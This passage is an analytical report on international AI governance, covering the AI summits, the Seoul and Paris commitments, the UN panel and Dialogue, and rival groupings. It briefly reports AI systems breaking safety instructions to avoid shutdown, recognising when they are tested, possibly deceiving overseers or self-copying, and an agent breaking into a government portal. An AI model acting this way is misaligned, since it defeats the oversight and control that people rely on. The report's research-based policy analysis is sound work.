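Civilian AI has its own series of summits, separate from the REAIM summits on military AI. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union acknowledged that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm. By the fourth, in New Delhi in February 2026, investment and access to AI had become the main subjects. All five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but it contains no concrete commitments and does not deal with weapons. The five have never all endorsed a text on AI in nuclear command.

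### What the host decides

The summit series has no charter, permanent secretariat or voting rule, which gives the host unusual influence. The host government names the summit, chooses its theme, decides whom to invite and prepares the declaration. Other governments comment on drafts and then sign or decline. One government's refusal cannot stop the rest from signing, but a host that wants many signatories, or one in particular, has a reason to remove text that those governments dislike.

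Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and its government, the Federal Council, made the main choices ten months ahead. The council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust", with two priorities, prosperity for all and trustworthy use. The council put the department responsible for communications in charge, supported by the departments for foreign and economic affairs, and appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who led the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, to run the preparations. The main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs, and the government has promised that sponsors will not influence the agenda. Other governments, companies and researchers can contribute through preparatory events in the months before, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) by BAKOM, the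 Swiss communications office. The United Arab Emirates will host the following summit in 2028, Swissinfo (2026) reported.

Who is invited to a summit can matter as much as its theme. Britain invited China to Bletchley Park, and China signed the declaration. But on the second day Britain gathered a smaller group to discuss how governments could test new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the leaders of ten countries, the EU and the main Western AI companies, but not China. Six months later the same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul. China's absence from that text therefore looks more like the continuation of a smaller group that Britain had already formed than a sudden withdrawal.

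### From catastrophic harm to investment

| Summit | Main commitments | Signatories | United States | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Study the risks of the most capable models together; develop national safety policies | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in 2024 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Link national safety institutes; work out when risks become severe | Leaders' text: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers' text: 27 countries and the EU | Signed both | Signed neither | Signed both |
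| Paris, February 2025 | Make AI open, inclusive and ethical; address risks to reliable information | 58 countries, plus the EU and the African Union Commission | Refused | Signed | Refused |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Share AI's benefits; voluntary initiatives under seven headings | 86 countries and two organisations at first; 91 in a later count | Signed | Signed | Signed |

At Bletchley Park, governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most advanced general-purpose models, known as frontier models. They were most worried about cyber attacks, biotechnology and disinformation. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they promised only to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and write their own policies, which could differ from country to country. Nobody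 had to test or delay a model. The declaration was valuable mainly because the United States and China accepted the same description of the danger, two weeks before Biden and Xi agreed in Woodside that their officials should discuss it.

Britain and South Korea co-chaired the Seoul summit and widened the theme to "safety, innovation and inclusivity". The ministers' text was still the most specific on extreme risks that any of the four summits has produced. The text, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), covers models that could help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. Ministers planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe and, according to the UK government's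 *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, wanted proposals ready for the next summit, in France.

France called its event the AI Action Summit and organised it with India. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, followed with a €200 billion fund. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence institute RUSI, reports that discussions of risk were "not so much deprioritised as excised". Participants who wanted to present company safety frameworks had to do so in nearby hotels. Knott's *Paris AI Summit summary* found nothing concrete on AI safety in the final statement. The thresholds that ministers in Seoul had promised to work on therefore seem to have disappeared at the summit where proposals were due.

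The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that 58 countries signed the summit agreement, while ThePrint's *Sharpening divide over global governance of AI* gave the total as 60 countries and organisations, probably because it included the EU and the African Union Commission. The United States and Britain refused to sign for nearly opposite reasons. According to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*, Britain thought the text lacked "practical clarity" about global governance and did not address national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that too much regulation could hold the industry back. France could hardly have satisfied both, since a more demanding text might have won over Britain but would have given the United States another reason to refuse.

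India solved this problem by asking for very little. The New Delhi declaration has seven headings, including access to AI resources, secure and trusted AI, science and skills (Bhavsar, *AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capabilities. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France all endorsed it, according to a list in Greater Kashmir, although TIME described China as "all but absent" from the summit itself. The Indian government published the final text and the list of signatories on 21 February, a day after the event closed.

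The hosts' interests explain part of this change. France and India wanted to attract investment, and according to TIME, both summits were as much trade fairs as diplomatic meetings. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, credits the Indian event with a $200 billion boost. The list of participants had also grown. Most countries do not build frontier models, and for them a shortage of computing power and trained people is a more immediate problem than a model escaping control. New Delhi was the first of these summits in the Global South, and a meeting only about extreme risks would have given many of its guests little reason to attend. The change of government in Washington in January 2025 also contributed, because hosts could then get an American signature only on a text that did not resemble regulation.

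*Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) welcomed the change as a move away from "theoretical hazards". Later events contradicted that description. Four months after the New Delhi summit, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal, and by the autumn of 2026 governments were again asking for agreements on incidents and control.

### The companies' promises in Seoul

Companies made the most demanding promises of the summit series. On the first day in Seoul, 16 of them, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon, xAI and China's Zhipu AI, made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more had joined by February 2025. The full text is in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

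Each company agreed to assess its frontier models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It would set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how it would keep its models below them. If it could not keep them below the thresholds, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Before the Paris summit, it would also publish a safety framework setting all this out.

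The text lets companies choose their own thresholds, with advice from their home governments where appropriate. They may withhold commercially sensitive details, and they may change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the change publicly.

Publishing a framework is the easiest promise to check, and by late 2025 twelve of the twenty companies had kept it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight that had not, including all three Chinese signatories. METR, an American research group that evaluates AI models, lists six companies with no framework in its index *Frontier AI Safety Policies*: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two are IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework covers AI on its own devices. The deadline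 probably still had some effect, since over half of the frameworks appeared in 2025, according to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

The frameworks the companies published are less impressive than their number suggests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria, drawing on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the scores were low. The researchers, who work for the non-profit SaferAI, acknowledged that AI companies have had far less time to develop such methods, but found the commitments so vague that an outsider could not predict what a company would do or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

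This is a serious problem for the promise to hold back a dangerous model. If a company never reports crossing one of its thresholds, outsiders cannot tell whether its models are safe, its tests are weak or its thresholds are too high. Companies can also change their thresholds. METR's *Published company policies* lists five versions of Anthropic's policy since February 2026. The Seoul text permits such revisions, and companies have good reason to update rules written for much weaker models, but frequent changes make it difficult to hold them to what they promised in 2024.

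### What continued between the summits

Two projects from the early summits have continued under later hosts. The first, the International AI Safety Report, reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how developers can reduce them. The British government told Parliament that it had commissioned the review at Bletchley Park as a "State of the Science" report led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist. An interim version, the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, appeared for the Seoul summit. The first full edition followed in January 2025, with an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

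The writers have kept working even when summit hosts showed little interest. In Paris the organisers put discussion of the new report in a back room, according to RUSI, and Knott notes that the summit's statement does not mention it. The team issued updates during 2025 and then published the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) the same month as the New Delhi summit. The report does not recommend policies, so governments that disagree about regulation can still use it. The UN has since set up its own scientific panel.

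The second project is a network of government institutes that test AI models. Britain opened the first institute around the time of the Bletchley summit, and the United States, Japan and Singapore soon followed. In Seoul, ten countries and the EU declared that they wanted to link these bodies. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members, which did not include China, were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

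The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its two best-known members, Britain's AI Security Institute and the American CAISI, have also dropped the word "safety" from their names. The new names may have made it easier for the Trump administration to stay involved, since they describe technical work rather than regulation. Members compare how they test models, which is useful because two laboratories can get different results from the same model if they phrase the questions differently or give it different tools.

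Both projects have staff and regular tasks, and neither needs presidents to agree on a text. But the network depends on members that could stop sending people, and its test results do not oblige any government or company to act.

### The Paris Call of November 2026

Leaders took up extreme risks again outside the regular summits. On 21 September 2026, leaders of more than 20 countries called for stronger human supervision of the most advanced AI systems. France did not sign, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. On 9 November, Macron hosted a meeting at the Élysée Palace that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. About 50 people joined by video. The Paris Call refers approvingly to a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which appears to be the September appeal.

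Six countries signed on the first day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) also lists ten companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Cohere, Synthesia, Sakana AI, Domyn and Black Forest Labs. Four research and civil society groups supported it, including SaferAI and Bengio's LawZero. The text stayed open for others to join. By the next day, the list in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) included Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but no longer Sakana AI.

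Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI dialogue with China, took part in the discussion. Google and Meta had both made the Seoul commitments, so their decision not to sign cannot mean that they object to all voluntary commitments.

The signatories made three groups of promises. They would develop a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, and publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format. Developers would follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and be able to shut down models under their control. Governments and companies would improve how they warn each other of serious incidents, and governments would give whistleblowers a confidential way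 to report dangers.

These promises vary in strength. The one on shutdown is fairly firm and covers models in training and in use inside a company, since a model can cause harm before its release. The signatories promise outside testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in keeping with existing practices, so a company could sign without changing anything. On incidents, they only "recognize the value" of better reporting and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. The United States and China had gone further in September by agreeing to set up a channel, though they too left out most of the details.

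CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Paris Call lacked teeth. This seems fair, because the text contains no deadlines, no common limit on acceptable risk, no body to check compliance and no date for a further meeting. It is weaker on limits than the Seoul commitments, because the companies did not repeat their promise to withhold a model they could not make safe. The published versions also differ. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes "verification" among the areas that need quick results, but the Canadian version omits it.

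The missing signatures weaken the text further. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft promised to comply with the standards of "competent national authorities", but the US government did not sign and has opposed most international texts on AI. Mistral AI's signature may be more useful, because METR had listed the company among those without a safety framework in late 2025 and the French government has now signed the same promises.

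Macron's defenders could reply that a text agreed at a one-day meeting was never going to contain detailed rules, and that a common format for test results would be a real gain if the institutes' network adopted it. It is reasonable to hope for this, but without a deadline nobody can say when the signatories have failed to deliver the format.

### Why the summits left out military and nuclear matters

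The Bletchley declaration does not mention military AI. In Seoul, ministers accepted a responsibility to manage the risks of "commercially or publicly available" frontier models. That wording would exclude a system that a contractor builds only for an army.

These texts mention nuclear weapons only as something that criminals or terrorists might build with a model's help. The Seoul ministers named chemical and biological weapons and cited Security Council Resolution 1540, which also covers nuclear ones. The Paris Call asks for particular attention to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) misuse. None of this affects a state that uses AI in its early-warning system.

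The omission probably has several practical causes. The first REAIM summit took place nine months before Bletchley Park, and the CCW's experts had been discussing autonomous weapons for years, so military AI already had forums. The civilian summits mostly bring together leaders, technology ministers and company executives, and few of the officials who prepare them work on weapons. The Swiss government, for example, did not name its defence department among those leading the preparations for Geneva. The EU also signs these declarations as a full participant, although it has little power over defence. Finally, hosts want signatures, and a passage on nuclear command would give the nine nuclear-armed governments a reason to hesitate.

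The separation is not complete, because in February 2025 France used the Paris summit to publish another declaration, on keeping human control of weapons that use AI. Far fewer governments endorsed it than endorsed the main statement, which it did not affect.

### Whether to bring them in

The best reason for adding military and nuclear matters to the AI summits is that armies increasingly use the same general-purpose models as everyone else. A model that invents facts when it summarises a long document can do so for a doctor or an intelligence officer. The institutes that test models have learned a great deal about such faults, and the companies that could correct them attend the AI summits but not the NPT conferences. Accidents can also spread between civilian and military systems, for example if a commercial AI agent strays into a military network.

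The summits also include most of the governments that an agreement on nuclear risk would need. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states (India, Israel and the five recognised by the NPT) endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but none of the nine voted for the General Assembly's resolution on AI in nuclear command.

However, these states may have signed in New Delhi because the text placed no obligations on their armed forces. In February 2026, most governments at the A Coruña summit on military AI did not endorse its declaration, among them the United States and China. Both were among the 88 governments and organisations that endorsed a civilian text in New Delhi that month. If Switzerland put nuclear command on the main agenda in Geneva, it could lose the participants who make the forum attractive, and the safety work would suffer too. Many developing countries would also have reason to complain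 if the nuclear powers' problems took up time meant for discussing access to AI.

The comparison exaggerates how much the subject affected participation. The A Coruña principles were more specific than the New Delhi declaration, and governments might have avoided equally specific rules for civilian AI. The United States also refused to sign the Paris statement of 2025, which did not concern weapons. But the risk to participation is real, and the likely gain is small, because a two-day summit that publishes a voluntary text could not make any government reveal how its nuclear command works.

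A host could get much of the benefit without changing the main declaration. Britain's separate session on testing and France's separate text on weapons show that a smaller group can meet alongside a summit without causing the others to leave. Switzerland is well placed to try this because it voted for the Assembly's resolution on AI in nuclear command and its ambassador presided over the CCW conference in November 2026. Geneva's preparatory events could include one on how commercial models fail when people use them to interpret warnings under time pressure. Technical staff from the institutes and the companies could discuss that openly, and no government would have to sign anything or describe its own systems.

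## The UN's civilian AI bodies and rival groupings

The AI summits need a new host each time, but the United Nations now has two standing bodies for civilian AI: a 40-member scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to every member state. The General Assembly created both in August 2025 without a vote and limited them to non-military uses of AI. Agreement has weakened since then. The United States voted against the panel's membership in February 2026, and in November a Russian draft supporting the two bodies passed a UN committee by only 79 votes to 57. The G7, the G20, the BRICS group and a new organisation led by China also work on AI, but of these only the G20 includes both the United States and China.

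### How the UN came to have an AI panel

In July 2023 Guterres told the Security Council that he welcomed calls for a new UN body on AI. In the speech, reproduced in CAIDP's *United Nations and Artificial Intelligence*, he suggested three models: the IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites; the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews the science without telling governments what to do. Governments eventually chose something close to the climate panel, the model that places the fewest demands on them.

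The Assembly began with two general resolutions. In March 2024 the United States led the first, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. China News Service reported that it passed by consensus and was the Assembly's first resolution on AI. That July China led the second, on helping developing countries build AI capacity, which also passed by consensus. In September world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy, in which they decided to set up a scientific panel and start a dialogue.

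Negotiators led by Spain and Costa Rica took another eleven months to agree on how these would work. The resulting UN General Assembly resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), appoints panel members for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. They assess existing research and write one summary report a year, which should be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

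The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Two ambassadors chair it and write a summary under their own names, so governments do not have to negotiate the text. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue must also consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. These will inform a review of the Compact during the Assembly session that begins in September 2027. At that review, governments may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. Until then, both rely on the UN's existing budget and on donations.

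### A vote on the members

Guterres recommended 40 people to the Assembly. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that there were more than 2,600 candidates. The United States asked for a recorded vote, and on 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed all 40 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

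The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of regulating a technology that she said would decide economic and strategic competition. Six months earlier, the same administration had let the founding resolution pass without asking for a vote. The objection is stronger against what the panel might lead to than against the panel itself, which only reviews research and cannot regulate.

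Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, citing links to Russian state institutions and a possible conflict of interest. Britain asked the members to agree on procedures for weighing evidence and handling disagreements, and to publish them. That was useful advice because the panel has no legal powers and its influence depends on governments trusting its methods.

Two of the 40 members are American and two are Chinese. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

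### What the panel has published

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had less than five months to write its first report. The *Preliminary Report* (2026) finds that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15 per cent. Companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models.

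The report finds that reliable methods for keeping highly autonomous systems under control are lacking, and that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will follow their instructions. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading systems are also getting better at recognising when someone is testing them, which makes good test results less reassuring.

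Governments therefore face what the panel calls an evidence dilemma. They need evidence before they act, but by the time it exists they may have missed their chance. The panel does not say how governments should resolve this. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the co-chairs made no policy recommendations because these would have politicised the panel's work.

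Much of this overlaps with the International AI Safety Report, so the new panel's contribution is more political than scientific. A government that had no part in the earlier report may find it harder to dismiss findings from scientists whom the Assembly appointed. Members still disagree on some points, and the panel's report presents only their "broad consensus". The panel plans shorter papers on AI and the environment, on child safety and on whether existing rules work. Its next annual report will go to the second Dialogue.

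### The first Dialogue in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Guterres spoke of 193 nations taking part, but the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports delegations from 163 countries. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* adds that more than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers. The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The European Union's representative asked for a credible scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

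The organisers did not intend the meeting to forge a treaty, GDN Online reported. Its main product was the co-chairs' summary, which describes four areas of "emerging convergence". UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's office for digital technologies, lists them:

- AI could do a great deal for development, provided countries build their own capacity as well as gain access to it.
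- Gaps in computing power, data and skills still shape which countries benefit.
- Human rights, and children in particular, need protection throughout the life of an AI system.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Hardly any government would dispute these points, and none of the points covers testing models before release, limiting dangerous capabilities or reporting accidents. The consultations before the meeting, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, help explain why. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. As at the New Delhi summit, countries without frontier developers cared more about access to AI.

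In his opening speech to the Global Dialogue, Guterres called for common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to evaluate and verify their risks (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). He also proposed a pledge that no company would offer an AI system to children without child-specific safety tests and independent oversight. These were his own proposals, and the Dialogue had no procedure for adopting them.

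Tanner and colleagues discussed the meeting with experts, who spoke anonymously under the Chatham House rule and were mildly positive. Several thought the panel had moved the UN's attention beyond capacity-building and into safety, and some saw the first real opportunity for the Global South to shape AI governance. Others found the talks abstract. One complaint was that the panel has three years to work, while the Dialogue will meet only once more under its present mandate. The resolution provides for annual meetings but sets venues only for 2026 and 2027, and the 2027 review could end both bodies.

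### Why military AI is excluded

The founding resolution limits "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue" to the non-military domain. Negotiators tightened this limit during drafting. The second revision of their draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), used "non-military domain" only to describe the scope of the Global Digital Compact. The third revision included a statement that the resolution did not "touch" the development or use of AI for military purposes. The fourth revision, of 17 July 2025, extended the limit to all the work of the Panel and the Dialogue, and the Assembly kept that wording.

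The drafts do not show which governments asked for these changes. The Compact was already a civilian text, and military AI already had forums in the First Committee and the CCW. It probably also mattered that the sponsors wanted to pass the resolution without a vote. Few armed forces would welcome questions from 40 independent scientists about their use of AI, so including military AI could have given military powers a reason to object.

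The civilian bodies' mandate excludes military AI, and the Assembly's 2024 resolution on military AI likewise "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain". Together the two mandates seem to cover all AI, though armies and civilians often use the same models. Guterres told the Dialogue that it was about civilian AI, but that "AI does not respect that line."

The main gap is the lack of a scientific body for military AI. Diplomats in the First Committee can debate human control of nuclear weapons, but no panel can tell them how often a language model misreads a radar report, or whether officers under time pressure notice its mistakes. The civilian panel has the expertise to review such evidence but not the mandate. The UN also has no body responsible for examining AI accidents that start at a company and alarm a country's military.

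The panel can partly solve this problem without a new mandate by studying weaknesses that civilian and military systems share, such as invented facts and misleading test results, without mentioning weapons. Delegates in the First Committee could then cite its findings. This would make it harder for a government to claim that these problems are speculative, although it would not reveal how any nuclear power uses AI.

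### Russia's draft in the Second Committee

In November 2026, Russia brought a resolution on AI governance to the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. The UN reported on 25 November that the committee had approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The Russian newspaper Kommersant gave the same votes for and against but 42 abstentions. The UN's figure is more authoritative because the committee keeps the official record. By that count, more states opposed the draft or abstained (104) than supported it.

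The text looks mild. According to EconoTimes, it presents the UN as a place for governments to discuss how civilian AI can help development, and it covers support for the panel and the Dialogue. Kommersant describes a 13-point document, one point of which says that human rights must be respected, protected and promoted throughout the life cycle of AI systems. The Russian broadcaster Vesti reports that the sponsors stressed that AI should not become the monopoly of chosen states or companies and called for wider access for developing countries.

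The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland objected on behalf of the European Union that the text broke with an earlier commitment. It also said the draft tried to shape a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had begun to discuss the substance. That process is probably the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact. Canada, Australia and New Zealand said their objections were mainly procedural. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to take part in the second Dialogue.

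Russia replied that its draft did not duplicate any process. Its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, accused Western states of using pretexts to delay important decisions, and said the draft's supporters wanted to build their digital future without "diktat" from a few countries and corporations. He was right that his opponents mostly attacked the procedure rather than the substance, but procedure matters for a body that began by consensus. If one country can reinterpret the 2025 bargain by majority vote, others may try the same at the review. Even Mexico, which voted in favour, asked governments to respect the mandates they had already given the panel and the Dialogue.

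The result is a poor measure of support for the panel, because the EU, which wants the panel to succeed, and the United States, which thinks it should not exist in its present form, both voted no. Some governments may also have been reluctant to endorse any text that Russia sponsored. The full Assembly is due to take up the draft in December, but the more lasting effect may be on the 2027 consultations over "common understandings".

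### Guterres's deadline

At a Special Summit on AI Safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026, Guterres urged governments to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. According to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), he suggested that countries could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

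The summit did not adopt this programme. Its Bridgetown Call to Action asks governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that participants had also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. They proposed regional pools of AI chips so that countries could share a basic level of computing power.

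The next day, Guterres explained how the UN might move from its present bodies to a framework. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) quotes him telling the Security Council that governments "must use" the panel and the Dialogue to build cooperation. In his view, the panel gives all countries the same evidence and the Dialogue gives each of them a voice. He also called putting AI into nuclear command a recipe for catastrophe, although these bodies are not allowed to discuss it.

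The UN's calendar roughly fits his deadline. The second Dialogue meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, chaired by the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, and the review of the Compact follows in the session that opens that September. Governments are also paying far more attention to AI. In the Assembly's general debate in September 2026, 128 delegations mentioned it, up from five in 2022, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). But the 2025 resolution calls only for common understandings on priorities. Governments would have to make a new decision to create independent oversight, and none has yet proposed a text for one.

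Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026. His departure matters for proposals that depend on the Secretary-General's attention, such as the Global Fund for AI that he promised in July to recommend to the Assembly. It does not affect the panel, whose members serve until February 2029, or the date of the next Dialogue. Each of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto a candidate for Secretary-General, and one of them regards the UN's AI work as an overreach. Any successor would therefore have a reason to avoid a public quarrel over that work, at least at first.

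A new Secretary-General could still adopt the deadline, perhaps more easily than Guterres, since governments often give a new leader some goodwill. But whoever holds the office, the framework needs a group of states to sponsor it before the May meeting. The US government is taking a different approach. *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that in September Trump brought together technology executives who signed an agreement based mainly on self-regulation.

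### The smaller groupings

| Grouping | Members | Main work on AI safety | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | Seven rich democracies, including the United States, with the EU taking part | The Hiroshima AI Process: a voluntary code of conduct and a reporting framework for AI developers | Updated the reporting framework in May 2026, but the leaders' texts in June did not mention it |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Non-binding AI principles of 2019 | Leaders meet in Miami in mid-December 2026 |
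| BRICS | Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa and newer members such as Iran and Indonesia | A 2025 leaders' statement on AI governance that favours a central role for the UN | Leaders have endorsed the UN's Global Dialogue |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 signatories, none of them Western | No safety commitments so far | States signed the founding agreement in July 2026; tentative headquarters in Shanghai |

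The G7 has produced the most practical work of the four. It started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, in which participating developers answer a common set of questions about how they identify and manage risks. G7 leaders then gave the process little support. At their summit in Évian, France, in June 2026, they adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting children online, and discussed AI issues that included sharing information about incidents. President Macron invited the heads of AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to a working lunch, which brought in the people who control the leading Western models but no one from China.

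The G20 has the best membership for an agreement on advanced AI. It includes six of the nine nuclear-armed states, among them the United States and China. Its AI principles, which it took from the OECD, call for systems that are robust, secure and accountable, but include no method for testing whether they are. The group works by consensus and changes its chair every year, so, as at the AI summits, progress depends heavily on the host, which is the United States in 2026.

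The BRICS countries have mostly supported the UN instead of building an alternative to it. Their leaders described the Global Dialogue as "an inclusive platform within the United Nations", according to CAIDP. This suits them because many developing countries vote with them in the General Assembly, where the United States has no veto.

China's organisation could become more of a rival to the UN bodies. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement at a conference in Shanghai a year later. China presents it as a way for countries to build their own AI and narrow the "intelligence gap", rather than as an exclusive club. The experts Tanner and colleagues consulted noted that few African countries had joined and few signatories were high-level, and judged it to be more about appearances than clear commitments. They also observed that Chinese companies had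 so far done more to build other countries' AI capacity, by releasing models anyone can download, than Chinese diplomats had by making promises.

The United States leads its own group, Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supplies of chips, minerals and AI equipment. It had 24 signatories after a meeting in Washington in June 2026, where 34 countries also joined the United States in a statement favouring growth in AI. Neither the initiative nor the statement deals with catastrophic risk. A country that joins one of these groups for access to chips or models may find it harder to criticise the safety record of the power that leads it.

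### Everyone, or the few who build it

The best argument for small groups is that computing power is concentrated in two countries. By the panel's figures, a rule that the United States and China agreed on and enforced at home would cover about 90 per cent of the capacity in the largest AI supercomputers, with the other 191 UN members holding the remaining 10 per cent or so. Small groups can also act faster, because a few governments can meet at a month's notice, whereas the UN took almost a year just to settle the rules for a panel and a two-day conference.

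But none of the four groupings offers such a small group. The G7 leaves out China, while BRICS and the Shanghai organisation leave out the United States. An agreement within any of these three would restrain its members' developers while leaving their main competitor free to continue. The G20 includes both countries, but its members are nearly as divided as the Assembly's. For limits on the most capable models, talks between the United States and China are therefore a better starting point than any of the groupings in the table.

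Universal membership has a different justification. EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports Guterres's view that countries exposed to the technology should have a voice in decisions about it. This is partly a matter of fairness, since a model built in California can disrupt a hospital in Kenya. It is also practical, because once a developer releases a model's weights, a rule that binds only the developer's country cannot stop misuse elsewhere. Officials far from the laboratory may also be the first to see an accident.

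The drawback of a universal forum is that governments there will keep putting capacity-building first, for understandable reasons, and safety will get whatever time is left. Some capacity-building helps safety too. The panel found that most countries cannot assess frontier models at all, so training and computing power would let more of them check what companies tell them.

Tanner and colleagues report that experts doubted the Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond to incidents involving downloadable models. One speaker thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions. That seems realistic, and incident reporting is the most promising place to try it. The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel, the G7 has discussed sharing incidents, and the OECD already has a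 system for classifying them. The co-chairs of the New York Dialogue could ask governments to accept one definition of a serious AI incident and one short form for reporting it. This would fit within their mandate, though it would fall far short of the framework Guterres wants.

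## Unofficial dialogues between experts

Some proposals for governments begin in unofficial dialogues between scholars, scientists and former officials. Participants cannot commit their governments to anything, so they can discuss subjects that diplomats avoid. In September 2026, two participants in a US–China dialogue on military AI proposed several safeguards, including a hotline for AI incidents. About two weeks later, their governments agreed to set up an incident channel, but there is no public evidence that the proposal influenced them. Such influence is hard to prove even for the Cold War's Pugwash conferences, which historians have studied for decades.

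### How the meetings work

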